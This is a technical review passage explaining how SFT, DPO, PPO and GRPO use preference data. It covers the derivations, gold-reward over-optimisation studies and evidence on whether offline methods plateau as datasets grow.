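# Offline and online preference optimisation: why SFT and DPO level off with more preference data while online PPO keeps improving

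## How SFT, DPO and PPO learn from the same comparisons

Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and usually a round of fine-tuning on worked examples. The judgements may come from paid annotators, users or another language model. Developers rely on them because people can often tell which of two answers is more helpful even when they cannot define helpfulness.

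There are two ways to use a stock of such judgements. Offline methods train the model directly on the stored responses. The best known are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses and direct preference optimisation (DPO). Online methods, of which proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the standard one, have the model write new responses throughout training and score them with a reward model, a second network trained on the stored judgements. Offline training is cheaper and remains in use. *Lecture 6* of Lambert's course on post-training lists Olmo 3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3, both from late 2025, among the models whose developers used DPO or a close relative. But online training usually produces a better model, and in many measurements offline methods gain less and less from additional comparisons while online methods keep improving. This is puzzling because both start from the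 same judgements.

### One comparison and what SFT takes from it

Summarising Reddit posts is a common test task in this research. The prompt $x$ is a long post, and a language model writes two summaries of it. An annotator then chooses the better summary, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$. The prompt, the two summaries and the annotator's label make one preference pair.

The model being trained is a policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. It writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole summary is the product of its token probabilities, and the summary's log-probability is the sum of its token log-probabilities. For a short summary, that sum might be −60 nats. A nat is the unit of the natural logarithm, and a gain of one nat multiplies the probability by about 2.7. A frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is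 the baseline for measuring how much the policy has changed.

SFT uses less of each comparison than DPO or PPO because it ignores the rejected summary. Minimising its loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, raises the probability of the chosen summary, $y_w$. The update is the same however strongly the annotator preferred $y_w$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) includes this method as a baseline called Preferred-FT. On Reddit summaries, it did not significantly improve on the fine-tuned model it started from.

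DPO and PPO get more out of the pair because both begin with an assumption about what the label means. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference:

$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(\Delta),\qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

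Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. If their rewards differ by one, the response with the higher reward has a 73 per cent chance, and if they differ by three, 95 per cent. Adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities, and the derivation of DPO depends on this. The model is an idealisation. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) use it for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but concede that it is not reasonable for data that pool many raters' judgements.

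### PPO: learn a score, then train on new responses

For PPO, the developer first turns the pair into training data for a reward model. This is typically a copy of the SFT model with an extra layer that outputs a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$. Its loss is the negative log of the probability that Bradley–Terry assigns to the annotator's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big).$$

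Averaged over the dataset, this pushes the scores of chosen responses above those of rejected ones, with less effect on pairs that the network already orders correctly by a wide margin. The developer then freezes the reward model. The two summaries are not used again in training, and from then on the annotator's choice affects training only through the reward model's scores.

What the policy should now maximise is expected reward minus a penalty for straying from the reference policy:

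$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The KL divergence is the average, over responses sampled from the policy, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted as a penalty for each nat of divergence. As Rafailov and colleagues explain, the penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto one high-scoring answer.

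In each round of PPO training, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the responses. The algorithm then subtracts $\beta$ times the log-ratio between policy and reference from each score. For example, if a summary is 2 nats more probable under the policy than under the reference, the reward model gives it 1.0 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the training reward is 0.8. PPO raises the probability of responses that did better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. The expected reward comes from a separate value model, trained alongside the policy. PPO also keeps each update close to the policy that wrote the batch. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, observe that this restraint, separate from the $\beta$ penalty, also slows the drift from the starting model. After the update, the policy writes new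 responses and the loop repeats.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024, removes PPO's value model. The policy generates a group of responses to each prompt, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then usually divides the result by the group's standard deviation. The rest of the training loop is similar to PPO's, and GRPO also trains on the policy's recent responses.

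### DPO: the same objective without the loop

Rafailov and colleagues started from the exact solution to the objective above. Lambert gives the algebra line by line.

For one prompt, write the KL term as an average log-ratio, flip the sign so that maximising becomes minimising, and divide by $\beta$:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)\right].$$

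Because $r/\beta = \log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm, into the denominator. Leaving out the arguments $x$ and $y$, which are the same throughout, gives

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right].$$

This would be a KL divergence if the denominator were a probability distribution, but its values do not sum to one. So divide it by its own sum, $Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, and call the result $\pi^*$:

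$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The quantity to minimise is now $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where the second term does not depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. This is the reference policy with every response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

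Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way in practice, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But the formula also runs backwards. Taking logs and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ where $\pi^*$ stood, and each response has a score that depends only on how far its log-probability has moved from the reference:

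$$s_\theta(y)=\beta\,\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

This score is the policy's implicit reward. The DPO loss is the negative log-likelihood of the label under it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_w)-s_\theta(y_l)\big).$$

The DPO loss is the reward-model loss with $\beta$ times the log-ratio between policy and reference in place of the reward model's score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents DPO and its relatives as solving the same problem as methods that train a reward model, using the same data. Swamy and colleagues prove that the two approaches produce the same policy under idealised assumptions.

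PPO and DPO use the same log-ratio differently. PPO computes it on a response the policy has just written and subtracts it as a penalty. DPO uses it as the score and computes it only on the two stored summaries, so it never evaluates the policy on anything outside the dataset.

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has moved the log-probability of the chosen summary from −60 nats to −58 and that of the rejected one from −55 to −58. The implicit rewards are $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (-3) = -0.3$, so the margin is 0.5. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(0.5)\approx 0.62$, and the loss is $-\log 0.62\approx 0.47$. Before training, the margin was zero, the prediction 0.5 and the loss 0.69. The chosen summary is now more than seven times as probable as it was and the rejected one about a twentieth as probable, yet the predicted preference is only 62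 per cent. A prediction of 95 per cent would require the two log-probability changes to differ by about 29 nats instead of 5. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from its starting point before the loss flattens out.

DPO's updates weaken as the margin grows. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(-\text{margin})$, where $\sigma(-\text{margin})$ falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.38 at a margin of 0.5. The loss depends only on the gap between the two changes in log-probability, so it would also be 0.47 if the chosen summary fell by 1 nat and the rejected one by 6. The SFT loss would reflect only the chosen summary's rise from −60 to −58.

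### One loss, two sources of responses

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) keeps DPO's log-ratios but changes the shape of the loss. If $h$ is the gap in nats between the two log-ratios, IPO minimises $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. With $\beta$ at 0.1 the target is 5 nats, the gap the example has now reached. IPO would no longer widen the gap and would resist any further increase, whereas DPO would keep widening it with three quarters of its initial weight. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that the squared loss is used to hold the log-ratios near the reference, because DPO can end up under-regularised, with a policy that converges to deterministic answers. The drawback, as *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out, is that IPO sets the same target for every pair, however clear or marginal the preference.

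Neither loss requires previously collected responses. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses to a prompt, a judge picks the better one, and the DPO loss is applied to the new pair. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, repeat this at every training step with a large language model as the judge. Their procedure works with DPO, IPO or any other differentiable loss in the family. The gradient does not account for the policy having produced the responses, so each update is computed exactly as in offline training. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes the objective as the ordinary DPO formula averaged over pairs from the current model.

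A comparison between DPO and PPO changes the loss, the source of the responses, and the number of networks all at once. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two using the same 13-billion-parameter starting model and the same pairs on each of five datasets, and PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across the benchmarks. That result helps someone choose between the methods, but it cannot show which of the differences produced the gain.

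Most controlled studies therefore take one loss and train with it both offline and online. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) use IPO rather than PPO, because PPO is designed to train on the policy's own samples and has no obvious offline version. (The paper prints the IPO target as $\beta/2$, which is probably a misprint for $1/(2\beta)$, since it also says that a larger $\beta$ regularises more strongly.) Swamy and colleagues use DPO. They train a reward model from the same checkpoint and the same pairs as the offline policy, draw 25 summaries per prompt, and pair the summaries that the reward model scores highest and lowest. They keep all hyperparameters the same for offline and online training.

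These designs isolate the source of the responses well, but they don't include PPO, so applying their results to it is an inference. Tang and colleagues expect only "some insights" to transfer. The designs also differ in how fresh their "online" responses are. Tang's policy generates new responses at every step, while Swamy's responses come from the policy the run starts with, either the SFT model or one already trained with offline DPO.

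### What "online" and "more data" can mean

A more serious ambiguity in the word "online" is whether people or a reward model judges the new responses. PPO generates new responses, but its reward model learned from comparisons of old ones. *D2PO* (2024) describes such methods as online with respect to the policy but not with respect to preferences, and warns that the reward signal may degrade as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared.

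| Setting | Who writes the responses | Where the preferences come from | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed responses and labels | Whichever models filled the dataset | Annotators, before training | SFT on chosen responses; standard DPO and IPO |
| Online sampling | The current policy | A reward model fitted to the old pairs | PPO and GRPO with a learned reward; DPO or IPO on new samples that the reward model ranks |
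| Online labelling | The current policy | Annotators or an outside judge, during training | Online DPO as Guo and colleagues run it |

With online sampling, all the human judgements that influence the policy are collected before the first update, whereas online labelling keeps adding new information during training. Guo and colleagues describe both reward-model methods and their own as having "online feedback", but add that a reward model trained on pre-collected pairs still suffers from distribution shift. Their judge was also a much larger model than the policy being trained (PaLM 2-L against PaLM 2-XS), so the advantage of their online DPO over offline DPO comes from both new responses and a strong new source of labels. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Model Post-Training* that "on-policy" and "off-policy" refer to whose responses drive the update, while "online"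 and "offline" usually refer to whether new interaction continues or the dataset is fixed, so these terms alone don't separate online sampling from online labelling.

"More data" is also ambiguous. Most plainly, it means more labelled pairs, the only kind of growth that adds human judgements. Online methods can also use more unlabelled prompts, because a reward model can score answers to prompts that have no human comparisons. Rafailov and colleagues mention that their PPO baseline used additional Reddit prompts that DPO did not. Swamy and colleagues tested the effect separately by nearly tripling the prompts for online DPO, and the win rate barely changed.

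Dataset sizes are hard to compare because extra pairs can come from new prompts or from more responses to the same prompts. The Anthropic dialogue dataset that Rafailov and colleagues used has about 170,000 conversations with one pair each. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) get 300,000 pairs from only 1,000 prompts by sampling 600 responses to each and pairing them off. Their dataset has more pairs but covers far fewer situations.

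Finally, a developer can make more passes over the same pairs. Gao and colleagues tested whether this substitutes for collecting new pairs when training a reward model. Four passes over a dataset instead of one left the quality of the resulting responses unchanged, while one pass over four times as many pairs improved it substantially. This matters because many published curves plot results against training steps, which can include repeated passes. In one from Guo and colleagues, offline DPO's win rate falls sharply around step 3,500 while online DPO's keeps climbing. At 128 pairs per step, the offline run had by then processed 448,000 pairs, several times the number in its dataset, whereas the online run had seen new pairs throughout. Such a plot shows much more about repetition than about what another 100,000 comparisons would do for DPO.

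### Measuring quality with a gold reward

Testing this with people would be very expensive, because one training run yields dozens of intermediate policies and people would have to judge all of them to produce an accurate curve. Gao and colleagues instead replaced the human judges with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, called proxies, on those labels just as they would on an annotator's. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against a proxy, either with PPO or by best-of-n sampling, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Finally, they graded the outcome with the gold model, which the policy never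 trained on.

The standard plot shows quality against KL divergence from the starting policy, with a point for each checkpoint. As the divergence increases, the proxy score typically keeps rising, while the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. This fall is over-optimisation, and Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to it that predict the height of the peak.

Tang and colleagues adapted the design to compare online with offline training. They relabelled four public datasets with an 11-billion-parameter gold model, then trained the offline policy directly on the relabelled pairs and the online policy against a proxy fitted to the same pairs. The policies and the proxy each had 770 million parameters. They measured quality as the win rate against a fixed opponent trained online with the gold model, using the gold model to judge responses to 2,048 prompts. They pooled offline runs over many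 learning rates, values of $\beta$ and training lengths but used only one setting for online training, which should favour offline training, if anything. Online training still generally did better at equal KL and reached a higher peak on all four datasets, though the difference in peaks was small on two of them.

The comparison of peak heights is more reliable than the one at equal KL, because peak height does not depend on the horizontal axis. Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same quality, and they warn against using KL to compare different methods. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, or change its behaviour a lot while KL stays small.

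The plot does not always favour online training, either. Rafailov and colleagues drew an early version in 2023 for a small model trained to write positive film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of KL, even when PPO trained directly on the classifier's scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the design to DPO. DPO has no separate proxy score to track, so the paper uses GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward, and the curve that Gao's team found for PPO also fits DPO. Aouad and colleagues update the original design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They also vary the number of comparisons and the KL budget separately, which earlier studies had not cleanly done. However, their policies come from best-of-n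 and a related reweighting of the reference policy, so the study does not cover PPO's behaviour during training.

A gold model is a convenient but imperfect substitute for people. In the basic design its labels are always consistent, unlike those of human annotators, although Aouad's team also ran versions with noisy labels. It is also a neural network much like the proxies, which may make its preferences easier for them to learn than a person's. The absolute heights of these curves are therefore weak evidence of human satisfaction. The design is better suited to comparing two methods trained on identical labels.

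## What happens to each method as preference data grows

One training method can beat another at every dataset size even if it gains no more from each new preference comparison. To test whether DPO and SFT level off while online training keeps improving, researchers have to train each method on datasets of several sizes. Few studies have varied dataset size, and most of those did so only for offline methods.

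### A constant gap on summarisation

Swamy and colleagues ran the most direct test, using Reddit summaries and the open Pythia research models. They compared DPO on the stored preference pairs with online DPO on the policy's own summaries, ranked by a reward model fitted to the same pairs. GPT-4o judged the finished models' summaries.

On the full dataset, online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO across three random seeds. Both runs took the same number of gradient steps, so extra training doesn't explain the gap. One offline pass followed by one online pass also did better than two offline passes. The team had tuned the offline baseline until it scored well above earlier published DPO results, so the comparison was not against a weak baseline. They also computed the regularised likelihood that both procedures are designed to maximise, to check that online training was not simply exploiting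 GPT-4o's preferences. Adding a round of online DPO after offline DPO improved that likelihood too.

When the comparison was repeated on smaller and smaller fractions of the dataset, online DPO, starting from the SFT policy, stayed roughly 10 to 12 win-rate points ahead of offline DPO. Adding preference data therefore changed both methods' win rates by about the same amount.

A constant lead of this kind can still save a lot of data. Suppose, for illustration, that every doubling of the dataset adds 5 points to both win rates. A lead of 11 points is then worth 2.2 doublings, so offline DPO would need about 4.6 times as many comparisons to catch up. In general, if the lead is $g$ points and each doubling adds $b$ points, offline training needs

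$$N_{\text{offline}} = 2^{\,g/b}\, N_{\text{online}}$$

comparisons to reach the same win rate, and the multiple is the same at every size. A plateau would be much worse for the offline method. Its $b$ would fall to zero while the online method's stayed positive, and no number of extra comparisons would close the gap.

If both methods' win rates climbed to 80 per cent or more as data grew, a constant lead in percentage points would mean a growing lead in reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, moving from a 50 per cent win rate to 61 takes a reward increase of 0.45, while moving from 80 to 91 takes 0.93. The conversion hardly changes in the middle of the scale (30 to 41 takes 0.48), so this matters only when win rates are high.

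The online run generates summaries for the prompts in the preference data, so a smaller dataset presumably gave it fewer prompts as well as a less accurate reward model. A developer with few labels but plenty of unlabelled posts could use those posts as extra prompts and get better results than the online run did on the smaller datasets. The effect is probably small, though, since nearly tripling the number of prompts barely changed the win rate when the preference dataset was at full size.

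The origin of the stored responses seems to matter more. The original comparisons pool summaries from many different models. When the team replaced them with pairs written by the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO starting from the SFT policy only roughly matched offline DPO, though a round of online training starting from the offline DPO policy still helped. So at least part of online training's lead of 10 to 12 points may arise because offline DPO trains on summaries unlike the policy's own, which would explain why the lead doesn't depend much on the number of summaries.

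Swamy and colleagues expect the gap between online PPO and the offline methods to close eventually, because enough comparisons would determine the best policy directly and a reward model would no longer help. They think the gap persists because summarisation needs far more comparisons than the dataset contains. The curve can't confirm this, because it ends at the full dataset with the gap still open.

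### Where DPO stops gaining

Adding more preference pairs can stop helping DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, treats the size of the DPO dataset as a setting to tune, like the learning rate, because scores did not rise steadily with more data. For the version of the model that answers without a long chain of reasoning, the team began with a near-uniform sample of 100,000 examples, then tried different mixtures and sizes and compared them on benchmarks for skills such as mathematics, coding, instruction following and chat. Scores improved up to roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, though the best number varied by task, and further optimisation lowered scores.

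This is good evidence about what a developer should expect from a large synthetic dataset, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the information in the extra pairs. If each run makes one pass over its data, as is common, doubling the pairs also doubles the updates. DPO's loss keeps pushing chosen and rejected responses apart even after the model ranks them correctly, so a long run can move the policy too far from its starting point. A drop in scores at 150,000 pairs could come from the extra updates, and a lower learning rate or a larger $\beta$ might remove it. The team also swept the learning rate, which reduces this concern but doesn't make it negligible.

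The composition of the added data also mattered. When the Olmo team gave coding prompts a larger share of the mixture, coding scores fell. Many of the examples paired a large model's response with a much smaller model's (an approach called delta learning), and the strength of the contrast varied between subjects. The sweep therefore tested adding more of a particular synthetic mixture, and there is no online run on the same pairs to compare it with.

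Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) report a flatter curve in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to follow system prompts with several constraints, such as a word limit and a required tone, over conversations of up to five turns. For each turn, the model wrote five responses, and GPT-4o-mini checked each one against every constraint. In each preference pair, the chosen response was the one that satisfied more constraints. Before DPO, the model satisfied every constraint on 55.9 per cent of instructions in SysBench, a test of 500 five-turn conversations. This rose to 66.7 per cent after DPO on 5,000 pairs, and was 67.6 per cent with 15,000 pairs and 66.8 per cent with 20,000. Two other measures, the share of individual constraints satisfied and the number of consecutive correct turns, changed by less than a point.

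The first 5,000 pairs added nearly 11 points, and the next 15,000 added almost nothing. To reach 20,000, the team sampled more responses to the existing prompts until they had enough usable pairs, rather than collecting new conversations. The model was therefore seeing further examples of its own successes and failures in situations it had already trained on. Reusing prompts is a reasonable way to save money on them, but this result is a reason not to rely on it. It is much weaker evidence of what 15,000 comparisons from new conversations would have done.

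The team's own method exceeded 67 per cent, which shows that this was not the limit of the model or the test. The method rewrites the instruction to fit the chosen response. If that response broke a limit of 200 words, for example, the instruction now asks for at least 200. The chosen response then satisfies every constraint, and the pair no longer trains the model to ignore some of them. Combined with a DPO-like loss that also requires a larger margin when the responses differ on more constraints, this reached 70.9 per cent with 5,000 pairs and 71.3 per cent with 20,000. This method is also offline and also gains little on this measure from more pairs, but it scores about four points higher because its pairs are better.

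*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a very small experiment. It tests DPO on writing sonnets, scored with chrF, a measure of overlapping character sequences. Datasets of 65 and 97 pairs gave gains of 0.28 and 0.19 points over the SFT model, but with 325 pairs built from only 65 prompts, DPO did not improve on it at any epoch. These differences are too small to support a conclusion on their own, and the three datasets differ in more than size. The proposed explanation for the lack of improvement with 325 pairs is that the model was trained repeatedly on the same prompts with slightly different rejected continuations, which fits the larger-scale result from Huang and colleagues.

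The evidence for some plateaus is weaker than it looks. *CodeDPO* (2024) reports that scores rose as DPO trained on 25, 50 and 75 per cent of a dataset of self-generated programs, with the gains gradually levelling off. On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, the score rose from 32.9 to 41.5 per cent, or 14 more problems solved. But going from 25 to 50 per cent doubles the data, while going from 50 to 75 adds only about 0.6 of a doubling. Even if every doubling helped equally, the second step would yield only a little over a third of the total gain, which would look like levelling off on a linear axis even without a limit. The small number of test problems also gives each score a sampling error of nearly four points, so the shape of the curve between three sizes is mostly guesswork.

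### Where DPO keeps rising

DPO can keep improving a model over the range where the Olmo developers saw it stop helping. In *Same Semantics, Different Paths*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found steady gains up to 100,000 examples on an unusual task, reading long documents as images of pages. This takes about 2.5 times fewer tokens than reading the text. On VTCBench, a test of retrieval, reasoning and memory over long documents, their main model, Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 55.6 when it read text but only 35.1 when it read images.

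The team built preference pairs from this difference without human judgments. The model answered each question twice, once from the text and once from the page images. The team used the text-based answer as the chosen response and the image-based answer as the rejected one, and filtered out cases where the text-based answer was wrong. DPO then trained the model to prefer the chosen response when it could see only the images.

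DPO scored 43.3 with 10,000 examples, 50.3 with 30,000 and 53.8 with 100,000. The extra examples came from a pool of 115,000 covering three kinds of task, so they added new documents and questions, not just new answers to old ones. The new prompts may explain why DPO kept improving here while Huang and colleagues found a flat curve. But the tasks also differed, and Liang's model had more room to improve because it started far below a level it could already reach by reading text.

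DPO's gains slowed as the data grew, from about 4.4 points per doubling between 10,000 and 30,000 examples to about 2.0 between 30,000 and 100,000. One possible reason is that its score was getting close to the 55.6 that the model reaches with text. The DPO model beat the text-reading model on the reasoning questions by 44.2 to 37.3, so 55.6 isn't a strict limit, but there may not have been much left to learn from the text-based answers.

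The same study includes an online method, although not PPO. In on-policy distillation, the model writes an answer from the page images, and the same network reading the text supplies a target distribution for each token of that answer. This method scored 49.9 with 10,000 examples and 54.0 with 30,000, while its lead over DPO shrank from 6.7 points to 3.8. The study did not test it with 100,000 examples because sampling new answers took too much compute, so we don't know whether DPO would have caught up. DPO needed more than three times as many examples to score almost as high, which matters less when examples are easy to get and sampling is slow.

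This comparison gives the online method an advantage that PPO would not have. In on-policy distillation, a copy of the model with better access to the document gives new token-by-token guidance on every answer the model writes. A reward model fitted to old comparisons has no such access. The gap still narrowed even though the online method had both fresh responses and new guidance on them, which counts against the idea that online training always gains more from added data.

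### When the online method declines

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, report an even less favourable result for online training. They trained Qwen3-8B on 100, 500 and 7,500 samples from MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. The paper gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | 100 samples | 500 samples | 7,500 samples |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
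| SFT | 44 | 61 | 72 |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct solutions | 52 | 49 | 47 |
| GRPO | 49 | 70 | 48 |
| DPO | 67–71 | 74 | 78 |

DPO scored highest at every dataset size and kept improving as the data grew. GRPO, the online method, improved sharply up to 500 samples, then fell to a point below where it started.

GRPO's reward here was not a learned one. It was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so errors in a reward model can't explain the decline. Xu and colleagues blame the way GRPO compares responses within a group. If all the responses to a problem are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the group average and there is nothing to learn from. For a group of $K$ responses and a probability $p$ of solving the problem, this happens with probability

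$$p^K+(1-p)^K.$$

With the paper's groups of eight, a problem that the model solves half the time gives an uninformative group less than 1 per cent of the time. For a problem it solves 5 per cent or 95 per cent of the time, the figure is 66 per cent. As training goes on, more problems become either easy or hopeless, so more of the computation is wasted.

This could explain why GRPO stopped improving, but not why it got worse. An uninformative group contributes no reward gradient, so it should leave the model roughly unchanged. The fall from 70 to 48 per cent needs another cause, such as unstable training or a bad setting for the larger dataset. The results look sensitive to settings. In a separate experiment with 100 samples and groups of four, GRPO scored 24 per cent, and selecting more diverse training responses raised its score to 53 per cent.

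The Olmo team worked around the same problem by discarding groups whose responses all receive the same reward and sampling until the remaining groups fill a batch. *Olmo 3* reports that this stabilised training and that rewards rose steadily. After DPO, a thousand steps of this training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's benchmark average from 72.7 to 74.1. The decline in Xu's table therefore seems to be a failure of one GRPO set-up rather than a general effect of training online with more data.

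The paper also does not define "accuracy" in the table. It may mean the share of problems solved, since the accompanying text reports that all methods scored zero on AIME, a harder mathematics competition. But the paper describes the held-out test, on 100 problems, as checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to a correct solution than to an incorrect one. DPO trains the model to do this, so it would have an advantage on such a test that might not carry over to writing solutions. With 100 test problems, the sampling error would be four or five points, enough to make DPO's rise from 74 to 78 uncertain but not GRPO's collapse.

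### SFT depends on what it copies

The best-known claim that SFT stops benefiting from more data comes from the 2023 paper *LIMA*. Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers and got a surprisingly good assistant. They also trained 7-billion-parameter models on 2,000 to 32,000 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. ChatGPT rated the results, and more data brought no clear improvement. They concluded that fine-tuning mostly teaches a model which style to answer in, which it can learn from few examples.

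LIMA used demonstrations rather than the preferred responses from comparisons, and its models are now several generations old. Newer tests do not show that SFT generally levels off with more data. In Xu's table, SFT gained 28 points between 100 and 7,500 samples, more than any other method, and cut DPO's lead from about 25 points to 6. In the image-reading study by Liang and colleagues, SFT on the text-based answers rose from 45.4 to 48.4 as the data grew, but DPO rose faster, and SFT went from two points ahead of DPO to five behind.

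For SFT, which responses the model copies seems to matter more than how many. When the Olmo developers continued SFT of their reasoning model on the chosen responses from its preference data, the model's benchmark average fell from 70.3 to 64.5. The responses came from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model than the one in training, but the developers suspect that they were still worse examples than those the model had already learned from. DPO on the same responses, paired with rejected ones, raised the average to 72.9. The test used only one dataset size, but it helps explain one kind of plateau. SFT pulls the model towards the responses it is given, so once the model has learned what it can from them, more of them can't improve it much and may make it worse. Correct solutions to mathematics problems remain useful for longer than typical answers to chat prompts.

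### A higher level, but not clearly a steeper slope

There is good evidence that online training usually reaches a higher level. Swamy and colleagues found this at every dataset size they tried, and Tang and colleagues found it with a different loss and a gold reward model. For PPO itself, the best evidence here comes from Ivison and colleagues, who compared PPO and DPO on the same data. PPO had a higher average score on all five datasets, none larger than 60,908 examples. On answers from Stack Exchange, PPO improved on the SFT model but DPO did not. PPO scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness.

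Those five datasets differ in subject, source and quality as well as size, so their results can't be combined into a single curve of performance against size. The experiments in which DPO levels off do vary the number of pairs, but they include no online run, so we can't tell whether PPO would have kept improving on the same data. PPO might have levelled off at the same number of pairs, but with better performance. Training against a learned reward also has diminishing returns, and a reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from a few thousand prompts may gain no more from another similar batch than DPO would.

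Only the summarisation experiment varies the number of comparisons for both an offline method and an online one with a learned reward, and its curves are roughly parallel. It isn't precise enough to rule out a small difference in slope. If the online method's lead grew by half a point with each doubling of the data, it would grow by only 1.5 points over an eightfold increase, which would be hard to notice in a gap that already varies between 10 and 12 points. But if the offline method had levelled off while the online one kept improving, the curves should have shown it, and they didn't. In the image-reading study the online method's lead narrowed, and in the mathematics study the online method was behind DPO at every size, though neither study used PPO or a learned reward.

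Nobody appears to have published a plot comparing SFT, DPO and PPO on the same growing set of comparisons, though one would help a great deal. The experiment would need to add new prompts along with new pairs, since resampling old prompts seems to cause a plateau by itself. It would also need to retune the learning rate and $\beta$ for each method at each size, so that a run on more data doesn't do worse merely because it is longer. Google DeepMind's finding that about 20,000 labels collected during training can be as effective as 200,000 collected beforehand suggests a large difference in how efficiently methods use data. However, those labels were on the model's new responses, and PPO with a fixed reward model gets no such labels.

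## The view that fixed responses set the limit

A preference label ranks two existing responses. If a model could learn to write a much better summary, but the dataset contains nothing like it, another ten thousand labels on the usual summaries will only refine their ranking and won't help the model find the better one. This is the simplest explanation for a plateau in offline training. In its strongest form, the data alone sets the limit, so no offline method could keep improving on labels of this kind, while online training avoids the limit because the policy keeps producing new responses.

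The argument depends on coverage, meaning how far the stored responses include those that a good policy, or any policy reachable in training, would produce. The argument holds exactly for SFT in an idealised case. It is harder to make precise for DPO, because DPO can raise the probability of responses that nobody compared.

### The ceiling on SFT

Suppose one model, the source, writes both responses to every prompt, a judge always picks the better one, and the supply of pairs is unlimited. SFT on the chosen responses then has a fixed target, the distribution of the better of two responses from the source, which is the same as best-of-n sampling with n = 2. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, work out how far the best-of-n distribution can differ from the source's.

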